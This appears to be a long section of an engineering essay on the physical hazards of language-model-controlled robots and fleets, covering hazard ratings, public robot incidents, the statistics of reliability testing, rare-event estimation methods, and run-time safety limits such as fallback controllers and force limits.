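The ratings below assume that a model glitches for several seconds and issues valid but wrong commands. They are rough estimates for typical cases, and a real assessment would cover a specific machine in a specific place.

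| Setting | Worst likely injury | Exposure | Chance to avoid it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small floor robot in an office | Slight | Frequent | Good | b |
| Large arm behind a fence | Serious | Rare | Poor | d |
| Humanoid among pedestrians | Serious | Frequent | Poor | e |
| Unattended building or factory software | None to serious | Rare | Poor | None to d |

The floor robot gets a low rating because it is light and slow, and an office worker can step over it. The same robot running the same model rates two levels higher, at d, if it works at the top of a staircase or in a care home, because it could fall on someone below or trip a resident who then breaks a hip.

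A fence keeps people away from a robot arm most of the time, but some still go inside. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace safety agency, cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened during installation, testing, programming or maintenance. In one example, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor then signalled the robot to resume its programme, as designed, and the robot struck the worker.

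A language model would make this kind of accident harder to prevent. OSHA notes that a robot's movements are predictable while the workpiece and surroundings stay the same, though complex programs contain rare movements that can surprise people. If the arm's next movement also depends on the text in an order, a maintenance worker can't learn the pattern by watching. The sensible precaution is to disconnect the model whenever someone is inside the fence.

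The humanoid gets the worst rating on every count. It is heavy enough to injure a child seriously, strangers walk past it all day, and its limbs can move faster than people can react. The people at risk are untrained passers-by who may walk up to it out of curiosity.

Unattended software is the hardest to rate. A glitch in a program that only orders printer paper can't injure anyone directly, but a glitch in one that controls ventilation or a steam valve could injure someone badly. Fewer people are exposed because nobody works nearby, but that also means nobody notices the fault. The integrator can rate the software only after listing everything the model can switch on, switch off or leave running. ISO 13849-1 may not be the right standard, because it refers designers to another series, IEC 61508, for protective functions that have to act less than once a year, as in some process plants.

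### What 70 joules can tell you

Engineers often start to estimate severity with the energy of the moving machine. A robot that weighs 35 kilograms and moves at 2 metres per second, a little faster than most people walk, has a kinetic energy of

$$E=\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2=\tfrac{1}{2}\times 35\times 2^2=70\ \text{joules}.$$

A 7-kilogram bowling ball dropped from a height of one metre hits the floor with about the same energy. The formula is useful for comparing designs because it shows that doubling the robot's weight doubles the energy, while doubling its speed quadruples it. OSHA recommends that a robot move no faster than 250 millimetres per second while a worker programs it by hand. At that speed, the same robot would have only about 1 joule of energy.

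But 70 joules doesn't correspond to any particular injury. If the robot runs into a freely standing adult of 70 kilograms and the two move on together, about 47 joules go into the impact, and the adult moves off at 0.7 metres per second. If the adult has a wall behind them, all 70 joules go into the impact. With a freely standing child of 20 kilograms, only about 25 joules go into the impact, but the child moves off at 1.3 metres per second and may fall head first.

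The distance over which the robot stops matters just as much. If padding spreads the stop over 10 centimetres, the average force is 700 newtons, whereas a hard shell that stops within 1 centimetre would exert 7,000 newtons. The same force does more damage through a metal edge than through a flat panel, and more to an eye than to a thigh.

The calculation can miss the main danger. A humanoid that kicks while standing still has almost no energy by this measure, because its body as a whole isn't moving. If it topples over and its centre of mass drops by 60 centimetres, gravity adds about 206 joules, three times as much as walking speed did. Motors can also keep pushing after the first contact and slowly crush someone. Even a small arm is dangerous if it is holding a knife, and OSHA warns that robots that can lift only 3 kilograms can be used in very dangerous applications.

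### Robots that went wrong in public

Several humanoid robots have alarmed or struck people in public. The reported causes only weakly support the claim that robots with AI are dangerous, though people often cite videos of these incidents as evidence for it.

In August 2026, a humanoid at the World Robot Conference in Beijing fell on its back and thrashed its arms and legs. According to NDTV (2026), its remote-control connection had reportedly failed, and several engineers tried to hold it down but appeared unable to switch it off at once. NDTV's account relies on a video from social media and includes no statement from the manufacturer. The Italian news agency Adnkronos gives the same cause but may have taken it from the same posts. Adnkronos also describes a second humanoid there that ran too fast, could not stop or turn, and crashed into a barrier.

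If the lost connection was the cause, the fault was in the radio link or in how the robot responded to losing it. A robot with no language model can fail in the same way.

A dancing robot at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in California knocked over tableware and scattered utensils across diners' tables, though nobody was hurt. Jacobs, in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*, describes an employee trying to restrain it while using her phone, apparently to find the controls in an app. Two colleagues joined in, but the robot kept going. The company said the robot was not malfunctioning but stood closer to diners than usual. That explanation is plausible, because a dance that is safe with two metres of space will hit things with half a metre, although a restaurant chain has an obvious reason to deny a malfunction.

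The third incident did hurt someone. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that a Unitree G1, a humanoid weighing about 32 kilograms, hit a child with a spinning kick at a show in China's Xinjiang region. The child collapsed in pain but was not seriously injured. According to the subheading, engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended", but the article doesn't name any engineers or explain the claim. If the claim is true, the robot performed a planned kick while a child was standing in the way.

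Unitree had another mishap in October 2026, when its new H2-X failed a side flip during a kung fu demonstration and lost part of a leg. The company had not commented on the cause when Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) appeared.

None of these accounts names a language model as the cause, and none cites an official investigation. They therefore don't support the claim that language-model glitches have injured people. They don't rule it out either, because a reporter can't tell from a video whether the cause was a glitch, a programming error or a loose cable. Determining that would require the robot's logs, which none of the accounts includes.

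The videos are better evidence about exposure and avoidance. Diners sat within reach of the restaurant robot's arms, and a child stood within reach of the G1's legs. Staff had to wrestle with two of the machines. Even someone quick to press an off switch would have been too late to stop a kick. This supports the humanoid's poor ratings in the table, which would be the same whether a language model, a remote control or a fixed dance routine produced the movement.

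These accounts include no estimate of how often such incidents happen. People share the video of a robot hitting a child and ignore the hundreds of shows where that doesn't happen, and nobody in these accounts counted the shows.

So the third premise of MiguelDev's argument, that a glitch in a machine with a body could be dangerous in public, is reasonable, but there is much less evidence that this has happened.

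### One fault in a thousand machines

A hazard rating covers one machine, but a company may run the same model in a thousand robots. Suppose each robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of glitching on a given day. If the glitches are independent, the company gets about one every ten days, and two or more on the same day less than twice a year, which staff can deal with.

Now suppose that all the robots respond to the same trigger, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of reaching all of them. The average is still one glitch every ten days, but typically nothing would happen for decades, and then a thousand robots would fail at once. Most tests measure the failure rate per robot, which would be the same for both fleets.

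Something close to this happened to Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of the city and put out its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. During the outage, many cars sent requests at about the same time. The requests piled up, and the cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended its service in the area.

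Waymo also reports that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings seem to have gone well. The consequences were still serious. According to the city's transportation authority (SFCTA), people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

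The number of cars involved is uncertain. SFCTA puts it at over 1,500, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's whole fleet in the city at about 1,000. SFCTA may have counted stops instead of cars, or one of the figures may be wrong.

Waymo attributes the delays to its confirmation procedure and doesn't mention a language model. It also doesn't say which models its cars use, so its account doesn't rule one out. The incident is evidence about what happens when a fleet shares a weakness, but it would be wrong to cite it as a language-model glitch.

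A simple model with invented numbers shows how a fleet can go from normal service to gridlock so quickly. Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once every 100 minutes, and the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. That makes 10 requests a minute, so there is hardly any queue. Then an outage makes each moving car request help every 25 minutes. Requests rise to 40 a minute, and the queue grows until half of the fleet is standing still. At that point the 500 cars still moving send 20 requests a minute, which the staff can answer, and each stopped car waits 25 minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote staff it has per car.

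The stalled cars also show a gap in the rating method. A stationary car can contribute to a death by blocking an ambulance, and the chance of that grows with the number of cars that stop at once. An engineer who considered only collisions would rate the car as harmless because it has no kinetic energy.

A similar stoppage followed in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the road. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports no injuries, although some passengers were reportedly stuck for nearly two hours. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* says Baidu had just over 1,000 driverless cars in the city. If so, roughly a tenth of the fleet stopped.

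Nearly four months later, neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article, attributes the failure to a lost connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a rule telling the cars to stop where they were. It also reports several rear-end collisions. If this unofficial explanation is correct, the cars followed a safety rule that was dangerous on a ring road.

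Machines that share a model fail together only if the trigger reaches them together. A strange product name on one parcel would affect one delivery robot, but the same name in a central database could reach every robot that handles the product that morning. Faulty updates and faults in serving software are worse, because they can affect the whole fleet within minutes and don't depend on what any robot reads.

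The operator can limit some of this harm. Installing each new version in ten robots before the other 990 would expose a fault that shows up immediately, such as garbled output from a bad update, but not a glitch token that nobody uses that week. Running two different models would keep half the fleet working if a trigger affected only one of them, but the operator would have to test and repair both. Using two models would not have kept Waymo's cars moving if both had sent their requests for help to the same staff.

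## Deciding how much testing is enough and what it costs

A trial of each new version in ten robots gives only weak evidence of how often the model glitches. If each robot takes 500 instructions a day and nothing goes wrong for a week, the model has handled 35,000 instructions correctly. That result is still compatible with a rate of one glitch in 12,000 instructions, and at that rate a fleet of 10,000 robots would glitch more than 400 times a day.

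No test can prove that a model is free of glitch modes when its input is open-ended, but a developer can work out how low a glitch rate a test can establish and whether that rate is low enough.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model glitches with the same probability $p$ on every instruction, independently of the others. The chance of getting through $n$ trials without a glitch is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one that would produce such a result only 5 percent of the time:

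$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the statistical rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in $n$ trials can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. The same reasoning, applied to successes instead of failures, gave the 98.5 percent figure for MiguelDev's 200 identical results.

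A fleet of 10,000 robots that each take 500 instructions a day receives 5 million instructions daily. At a glitch rate of one in 10 million, the fleet would still glitch about once every two days. To show that the rate is below that level, the developer needs 30 million trials without a glitch. If each trial only requires the model to respond to text, a large developer could run 1,000 a second and finish in a little over 8 hours. If a robot has to carry out each instruction and takes 30 seconds, the test needs 28.5 years of robot time, or 104 days with 100 robots working around the clock.

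| Glitches in the whole fleet | Clean trials needed | Time in text | Robot time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten a day | 1.5 million | 25 minutes | 1.4 years |
| Fewer than one every two days | 30 million | 8.3 hours | 28.5 years |
| Fewer than one a month | 450 million | 5.2 days | 428 years |
| Fewer than one a year | 5.5 billion | 63 days | 5,200 years |

To show that a fleet glitches less than once in a given period, the developer needs to test three such periods' worth of the whole fleet's work without seeing a glitch. Thirty million trials amount to only six days of the fleet's work, so in the first week after release the fleet would carry out more instructions near the public than the developer had tested.

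A good model can also fail the test by bad luck. A model that glitches once in 100 million instructions is ten times better than the target, but it has a 26 percent chance of glitching at least once in 30 million trials and failing. The developer can decide in advance to allow one glitch, which raises the number of trials needed to about 47 million but lowers that model's chance of failing to 8 percent.

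These figures assume that testers detect every glitch, but nobody can read 30 million outputs, so a program has to check them. If the program misses half of all glitches, the bound doubles to $6/n$. If it wrongly flags one output in 10,000, staff have 3,000 false alarms to review.

### Why the choice of inputs matters

The rule of three assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of what the robots will meet. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain why this matters so much for software. A program's faults are there from the start, unlike a bearing's, which develop with wear. The program fails at random times only because the inputs that expose its faults arrive at random times.

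A glitch that always follows its trigger therefore occurs exactly as often as the trigger. Suppose the string "fortawesome" always makes a certain robot glitch. If it appears in one instruction in 10 million, the glitch rate is one in 10 million. If a warehouse then starts to stock a product with that name and the string appears in one instruction in 1,000, the fleet will glitch 5,000 times a day, even though nobody has changed the model. Although the 30 million clean trials were good evidence about the old mix of instructions, they are almost no evidence about the new one. An attacker who can choose the input can trigger the glitch at will, however rare the string normally is.

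Repeated inputs can also make a test look larger than it is. If a tester draws 30 million trials from a list of 20,000 instructions, and the model always picks its most probable token, each instruction gives the same result about 1,500 times, so the tester has made only 20,000 distinct checks. Repetition is more useful when the software picks tokens at random, because the same instruction can then succeed many times before it fails, but it still can't expose a trigger that isn't on the list.

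Testing every token in the vocabulary fills part of this gap because it covers even tokens that rarely occur in use, but testing most combinations of tokens still depends on sampling.

To catch a model going off course during long runs, testers have to make each trial a whole run instead of a single instruction. If a fault takes a month of accumulated history to develop, 30 million trials would take 2.5 million years of operation. Even a simulator running a thousand times faster than real time would need 2,500 years.

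### What aviation and road testing found

Butler and Finelli worked at NASA, where the target for critical flight software can be a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy of the system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at the same time, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and a single failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

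They also consider two ways around the problem. One is to measure how quickly a program's failure rate falls as testers remove bugs, then extrapolate. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight target. Finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years, because each remaining bug shows up less often than the one before.

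A developer who finds a glitch after 20 million clean trials can't just fix it and run another 10 million, because the repaired model is a new program. The count has to start again, preferably with new inputs, since the repair may work only on the failures used to develop it.

The other way to reduce testing is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority output, which helps most if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A robot maker that uses two language models and acts only when they agree can't assume independence either, especially if both were trained on much the same web text. It would have to measure how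 often they fail together, and showing that this rate is below one in 100 million takes 300 million trials without a joint failure, as many trials as a single model would need.

Their exception is a slow system that testers can run much faster than it operates. If the system receives $K$ inputs an hour, a test takes $R$ hours per input, and the acceptable chance of failure in $t$ hours is $P$, the average time before a test of a system that only just meets the target produces a failure is roughly

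$$D \approx \frac{RKt}{P}.$$

For the flight target and tests that take a tenth of a second each, $D$ is 1.14 million years at ten inputs a second, 31.7 years at one input an hour and 1.3 years at one input a day. Butler and Finelli don't find the shorter times very promising, because systems with infrequent inputs usually need longer to process each one, and flight controls receive inputs frequently.

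A language model that plans for a robot is better suited to this kind of testing. A robot that takes 500 instructions a day would receive about 208 million of them in the ten million hours that define level e. In about a week, a developer could run the 625 million clean text trials needed to show a comparable rate. For a VLA that outputs six movements a second, the equivalent test would take 3,400 years on one graphics card, or four months on 10,000, if each card can only just keep up with the robot. It would also need a simulator that produces realistic camera images throughout. The text trials cover only the planner's words, not what happens when a robot follows them.

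*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, found that proving statistically that an automated vehicle is safe would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The lower figure follows from the rule of three. US drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so showing that a car is no worse takes about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need almost 14 years to drive that far.

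Proving that a car is slightly safer takes far more driving, because testers have to record enough deaths to distinguish two similar death rates. If a car is really 20 percent safer, a test with 95 percent confidence needs about 14 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Paddock told Automotive Fleet that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety.

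Less serious events are easier to measure because they happen more often. In an exchange between safety engineers, one read RAND's graph as implying that a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, added that the automated cars would have to encounter the same conditions as the human drivers, in the same range and frequency. Robot makers could count dropped objects and light collisions. But a robot that never brushes against a shelf might still drive down the stairs, so these counts help only if the minor events have the same causes as the serious ones.

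Experts on critical software broadly agree about these limits. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, even IEC 61508, a safety standard that recommends statistical testing, states that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

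### Estimating a rare output without waiting for it

Testers don't always have to wait for a failure. They can make it more common and then correct for having done so. Suppose a product name appears in one instruction in a million and always causes a glitch. Random sampling takes about a million trials to meet it once. A tester who puts the name into half of the test instructions sees a glitch in half of them. The name is now 500,000 times as common as in real use, so the tester counts each glitch as 1/500,000 of a glitch and gets the correct rate of one in a million. This technique is called importance sampling:

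$$\Pr(\text{glitch}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,g(x)\right]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ in real use, $q(x)$ is its probability in the test, and $g(x)$ is 1 if the input causes a glitch and 0 otherwise.

The hard part is finding which inputs to make more common. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used the model's gradients to find input tokens that raise the score of a chosen output token. They tested three tiny models, with one, two and four layers. For each of eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python tokens, they tried to estimate how often a given token would be the model's top choice. They had already measured these frequencies, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model calls,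 too few to expect even one example of most of these outputs.

Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't look for triggers. It records the network's final internal vector for many inputs, splits each vector into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns $n$ vectors into $n^2$ artificial ones, so tens of thousands of real samples can produce billions, some of which lead to the rare output. The calculation is valid only if the two parts vary independently. In their comparison, this method did worse than importance sampling, but both did better than random sampling.

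How each method fails matters more for safety than its average score. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison and found that importance sampling often found no trigger for the rarest outputs, so it estimated their probability as exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had corrected such estimates before scoring them, but they fitted the correction to the known answers, which a robot maker would not have. The recombination method avoids zeros but overestimates, especially for the rarest outputs.

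Parulekar and Liu's own method works toward the rare output in stages. A one-in-a-million event can be the last of six stages, each reached by one in ten samples from the stage before, and a one-in-ten chance is easy to measure. The method's estimates are less biased but vary more in accuracy from one output to another. If underestimates are much worse than overestimates, the recombination method is still better. For a robot maker, an estimate of zero is the worst error, because it looks like proof that the model is safe.

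This work is far from a test for glitches in robots. The inputs are random tokens rather than sentences, the rare output is a single token chosen in advance, and the models are far smaller than any that people use. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as "not a formal safety-certification method".

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with full-sized Claude models. They measure how likely each test query is to produce an unwanted behaviour, even if it hasn't done so yet, and forecast how bad the worst query will be in a much larger set. If $Q(n)$ is the chance of the behaviour on the worst query in $n$, the method assumes that

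$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

and estimates the constants $C$ and $k$ from the ten riskiest test queries. Suppose the worst instruction in 100 has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a glitch, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 1,000 chance. As a power of ten, the chance went from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$, so the exponent shrank by a quarter. Shrinking it by a quarter again gives $10^{-2.25}$, or one in 180, for the worst in 10,000, and about one in 50 for the worst in 100,000.

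Tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been much larger. In a smaller experiment that sampled complete answers, the average error was a factor of 1.5. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, so a developer would need about 5,000 test instructions to forecast one day of the fleet's work and 150,000 to forecast a month.

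This could work for glitches that become gradually more likely from one input to the next. It would probably miss a glitch token that always derails the model while similar strings never do, because the other results would contain no sign of it. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries come from the same source as real ones, so a new product name is as much of a problem here as for the rule of three.

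Methods from 2026 focus on one fixed prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, samples from the altered version, and reweights the results. This might also work for loops if a developer could make a version of the model prone to repetition.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an altered version. A program generates many answers at once and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it copies the partial answers that seem to be heading towards the rare output and drops some of the others, while keeping the total probability of each group the same.

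Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial answers, together representing 1 percent of the probability, have started to repeat a phrase. The program replaces them with 500 copies, each representing a probability of one in 50,000, and cuts the remaining 990 to 500. If 5 of the copies end in a permanent loop and none of the other answers do, the estimated chance of a loop is $5/50{,}000$, or one in 10,000. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the program groups the answers, although poor grouping makes individual estimates less precise. They tested the method on outputs such as toxic stories, not on loops, and a robot fleet would meet millions of different prompts instead of one.

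*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its infancy, which seems fair. These methods are already useful for comparing two versions of a model on a known weakness. An integrator who rents a model through an API could use only some of them, such as Jones and colleagues' forecasts from repeated sampling, because most of the others need access to the network's internal activity. The methods also can't predict faults in serving software that nobody has installed yet.

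### What testing and waiting cost

The price of a test depends mostly on whether it needs a robot. Suppose a text trial uses 600 tokens and a million tokens cost $1. Thirty million trials would then cost $18,000, or $1.80 for each of the 10,000 robots. The same number of trials on real robots would take 250,000 hours. At $50 an hour for the machine, space and supervision, they would cost $12.5 million, or $1,250 per robot.

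Updates multiply these costs. A company that releases a new version every month would spend $216,000 a year on text trials and $150 million on robot trials, and would need 342 robots used only for testing. It can't safely skip testing minor updates, because an optimisation of the serving software made ChatGPT produce nonsense in February 2024. Long tests can also delay repairs. If a new version fixes a dangerous fault but needs 104 days of trials, the fleet must either run the faulty version during that time or stand idle.

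The best-known argument about delay comes from RAND's work on cars. *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017) notes that crashes killed more than 35,000 people in the United States in 2015 and injured 2.4 million. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modeled what would happen if automated cars went on sale when they were 10 percent safer than the average driver, compared with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. The model covered 500 scenarios, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*. Waiting did not save lives in the long run in any of them, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Kalra calls this "a clear example of the perfect being the enemy of the good" in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*.

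The argument is that a slightly safer car prevents some deaths straight away, and that cars in use improve faster than cars that aren't. It could apply to robots too. Suppose a kind of warehouse work injures 1,000 people a year, and robots would reduce that by 10 percent now, or by 90 percent if the maker spent five more years on development. Releasing them now would prevent 500 injuries over those five years, and would cause no extra injuries later as long as it didn't slow down the improvement.

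### When the argument for release fails

Eight hours of text trials and a token repair that costs less than $33 in computing won't keep a useful robot off the market for long, so delay is a poor reason to skip them. It is a stronger reason to reject a demand for 28.5 years of robot trials, or for proof that no glitch remains, which would postpone the robots indefinitely.

It also depends on the machine being safer than what it replaces. If the warehouse robots were 10 percent more dangerous than the current method, releasing them early would cause 500 extra injuries instead of preventing 500. To distinguish a 10 percent improvement from none, by the same standards as for the cars, the robots would have to do about as much work as currently produces 600 injuries, which in this example is seven months of work for the entire industry. Nobody could collect that evidence before releasing the robots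 in large numbers.

RAND's two studies, both of which Kalra worked on, are in tension. The 2017 study recommends releasing cars once they are slightly safer than people, but by the reasoning of the 2016 study, proving this would take billions of miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock recommend new ways of testing and rules that can adapt as the technology develops. That is sensible, but it means that the cars will still be undergoing testing when people first share the road with them.

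Many robots would not reduce any harm comparable to the tens of thousands of deaths that human drivers cause each year. Human dancers in hot pot restaurants, for example, presumably injure very few people, and if a dancing robot arrives a year late, the restaurant loses some publicity. The case for early release is much stronger for a robot that lifts heavy boxes or inspects burning buildings. Its maker should have to name the injuries it expects the robot to prevent, because a general appeal to progress would justify releasing any machine.

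Bystanders are another difficulty, because they didn't choose the risk. A warehouse owner who buys a robot saves money, and workers may have fewer back injuries, but a child at a public show gets a few minutes of entertainment for standing near a machine that can kick. A total count of injuries doesn't show which of these people get hurt. This objection is weaker for cars, since pedestrians never agreed to be near human drivers either, and a safer car reduces a risk they already face. It is strongest where a robot brings a new danger to people who gain little from it. In those cases, the maker should have to show a very low rate of harm, even if the robot prevents more injuries elsewhere than it causes.

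A developer can keep injuries rare without making glitches equally rare. At one glitch in 10 million instructions, the fleet of 10,000 robots has a glitch every two days. If a speed limit and an emergency stop independent of the model prevented injury in 999 of every 1,000 glitches, someone would be injured about once every five and a half years. To show the same injury rate without that protection, the developer would need 30 billion trials without a glitch, which would take almost a year in text or 28,500 years of robot time. Spending on protection can therefore replace a great deal of testing, provided that the protection still works when the model glitches.

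## Limiting what a machine can do when its model glitches

Engineers who design these limits assume that the model will eventually glitch. They put several barriers between the machine's text input and the people nearby, so that a fault must get past all of them to hurt anyone. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats limits that act while the machine runs as a practical complement to testing, because realistic machines with learned components still cannot be completely verified.

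### Filters, command checks and timeouts

The earliest place to stop a glitch is the model's input. A filter can compare each incoming token with a list of glitch tokens the developer couldn't repair. It has to run after the tokenizer, because the same letters can be harmless when split differently. If it finds a match, it should hold the whole order for a person to review. Deleting only "fortawesome" from "pick up the box marked fortawesome" would leave an instruction to pick up an unspecified box. The filter stops little besides known glitch tokens. It would let through a message of three hyphens, and it can't catch loops or serving faults, which start after it runs.

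The integrator can also check the output by allowing only a short list of commands, each with limits on its values, such as a drive command of at most one metre. This stops gibberish and extreme values. Further conditions can block some valid commands that come at the wrong time, such as "open valve" while the pressure is too high. But a command that meets every condition passes even if nobody wanted it, and nearly every output from a vision-language-action model is within range.

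It is safer to let a planner write freely and reject bad output than to force its output into the right format, because a rejected output leaves a record that something went wrong.

Loops need a different check. If a planner's commands never exceed 50 tokens, the software can cut off its output at 200 tokens instead of letting it produce 138,000 blank characters. Repeated commands are harder to judge, because a warehouse robot may be right to pick up a box 300 times in a row, so the software should check for repeated commands that produce no result. A rule to call a person after three failed docking attempts would have ended the Butter-Bench spiral much earlier. Neither check catches a single wrong command or a long series of commands that strays from the task without repeating.

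A timeout limits how far a robot can travel on an outdated command. If each command expires after $T$ seconds and the robot moves at speed $v$, it covers at most $vT$. At half a metre per second with a 5-second timeout, that is 2.5 metres, compared with 30 metres without a timeout if the model reasons for a minute. The robot would lose time by standing still for the other 55 seconds, but the timeout works the same way whether the model is stuck in a loop or doing a long calculation. A timeout much shorter than 5 seconds would make the robot stop and start constantly, because the models that Berman and colleagues tested needed 2.5 to 5 seconds per command even without long reasoning.

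### A simple controller that takes over

The Simplex architecture, a common form of run-time assurance, pairs a complex controller, which may contain a language model, with a simple, safe controller that engineers have verified. A monitor checks the machine's physical state many times a second. It uses a switch to hand control to the safe controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover it.

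For a wheeled robot near a staircase, the calculation is short. Let $d$ be the distance to the edge, $v$ the robot's speed, $t_r$ its reaction time and $a$ its braking rate. The robot can still stop in time as long as

$$h = d - v\,t_r - \frac{v^2}{2a} \ge 0.$$

At 0.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 0.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 35 centimetres to stop. $h$ therefore reaches zero 35 centimetres from the edge, and the safe controller has to take over by then. It does so whether the model glitched, lacked the information that the robot had wheels, or was steering the robot there to photograph the stairs. The robot needs a sensor that can detect the edge.

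So this layer can stop glitches from all five causes, but only if the danger shows up in something the monitor measures. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested a version for mobile robots that follow a path. The robots stayed safe when the researchers injected faults and when the complex controller was a network trained to imitate demonstrations. An injected fault is a fair substitute for a glitch here because the monitor reacts only to physical effects.

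Relying on a safe controller reduces the robot's performance. As Jäger and colleagues explain, the complex controller can operate only in conditions from which the safe controller is proven to recover. If engineers can prove recovery only from slow speeds, the safe controller will take over whenever the robot moves faster.

Instead of a switch, some designs use a safety filter that changes each proposed movement only as much as needed to keep $h$ at or above zero. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes how a correction can move a VLA-controlled robot into a situation that its training demonstrations didn't cover. The VLA may then behave more erratically than before, much as one early mistake leads to others in Wu and colleagues' formula. The paper's remedy is to record more varied demonstrations.

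Run-time assurance could also make updates much cheaper. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes the hope that the safety argument can rest on the check alone, so that a developer can replace the model without repeating the argument. In the earlier example, that would save most of the $150 million a year spent on robot trials. But the paper, which is still a draft, finds that one widely used way of certifying such checks breaks this separation between the check and the model. It would be easy to lose the separation by letting the monitor rely on the model's own description of the scene. If that description shows clear floor where there is a staircase, the monitor fails along with the model.

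Most of these systems protect the vehicle rather than its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that they check mainly for collisions and road-boundary violations, not for commands that make the journey impossible to complete. A delivery robot could go to the wrong door without triggering any of them.

### Speed, force and distance limits

The limits that protect people most directly should run on separate hardware, so that a fault in the model's computer can't disable them. *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, from the automation trade association A3, lists four techniques for robots that share a space with workers: a monitored stop, hand guiding, a minimum distance, and limits on power and force.

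Suppose a robot moves at 2 metres per second and needs 0.1 seconds to detect a person and 0.4 seconds to brake. It covers 0.6 metres before it stops. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in the same half second. The robot therefore has to react when the person is still 1.4 metres away, which is more than the usual gap between restaurant tables.

If the robot may touch people, the permitted force depends on whether they can move away. IBF Solutions, a machine safety company, explains that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the international standard for industrial robot systems, distinguishes a body part the robot clamps from one it only pushes. The standard limits both force, which matters most for broad or padded surfaces, and pressure, which matters most for sharp edges. Inmotion's *Cobot Safety*, a vendor's guide, gives a chest limit of 140 newtons for a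 clamped person and about twice that for brief contact. A designer should take the exact values from the standard.

A force of 140 newtons is roughly the weight of 14 kilograms resting on the chest. To relate that force to speed, suppose the 35-kilogram robot from the earlier example has padding that compresses by 2 centimetres like a spring. The padding absorbs energy $\tfrac{1}{2}Fd$, where $F$ is the peak force and $d$ is the compression.

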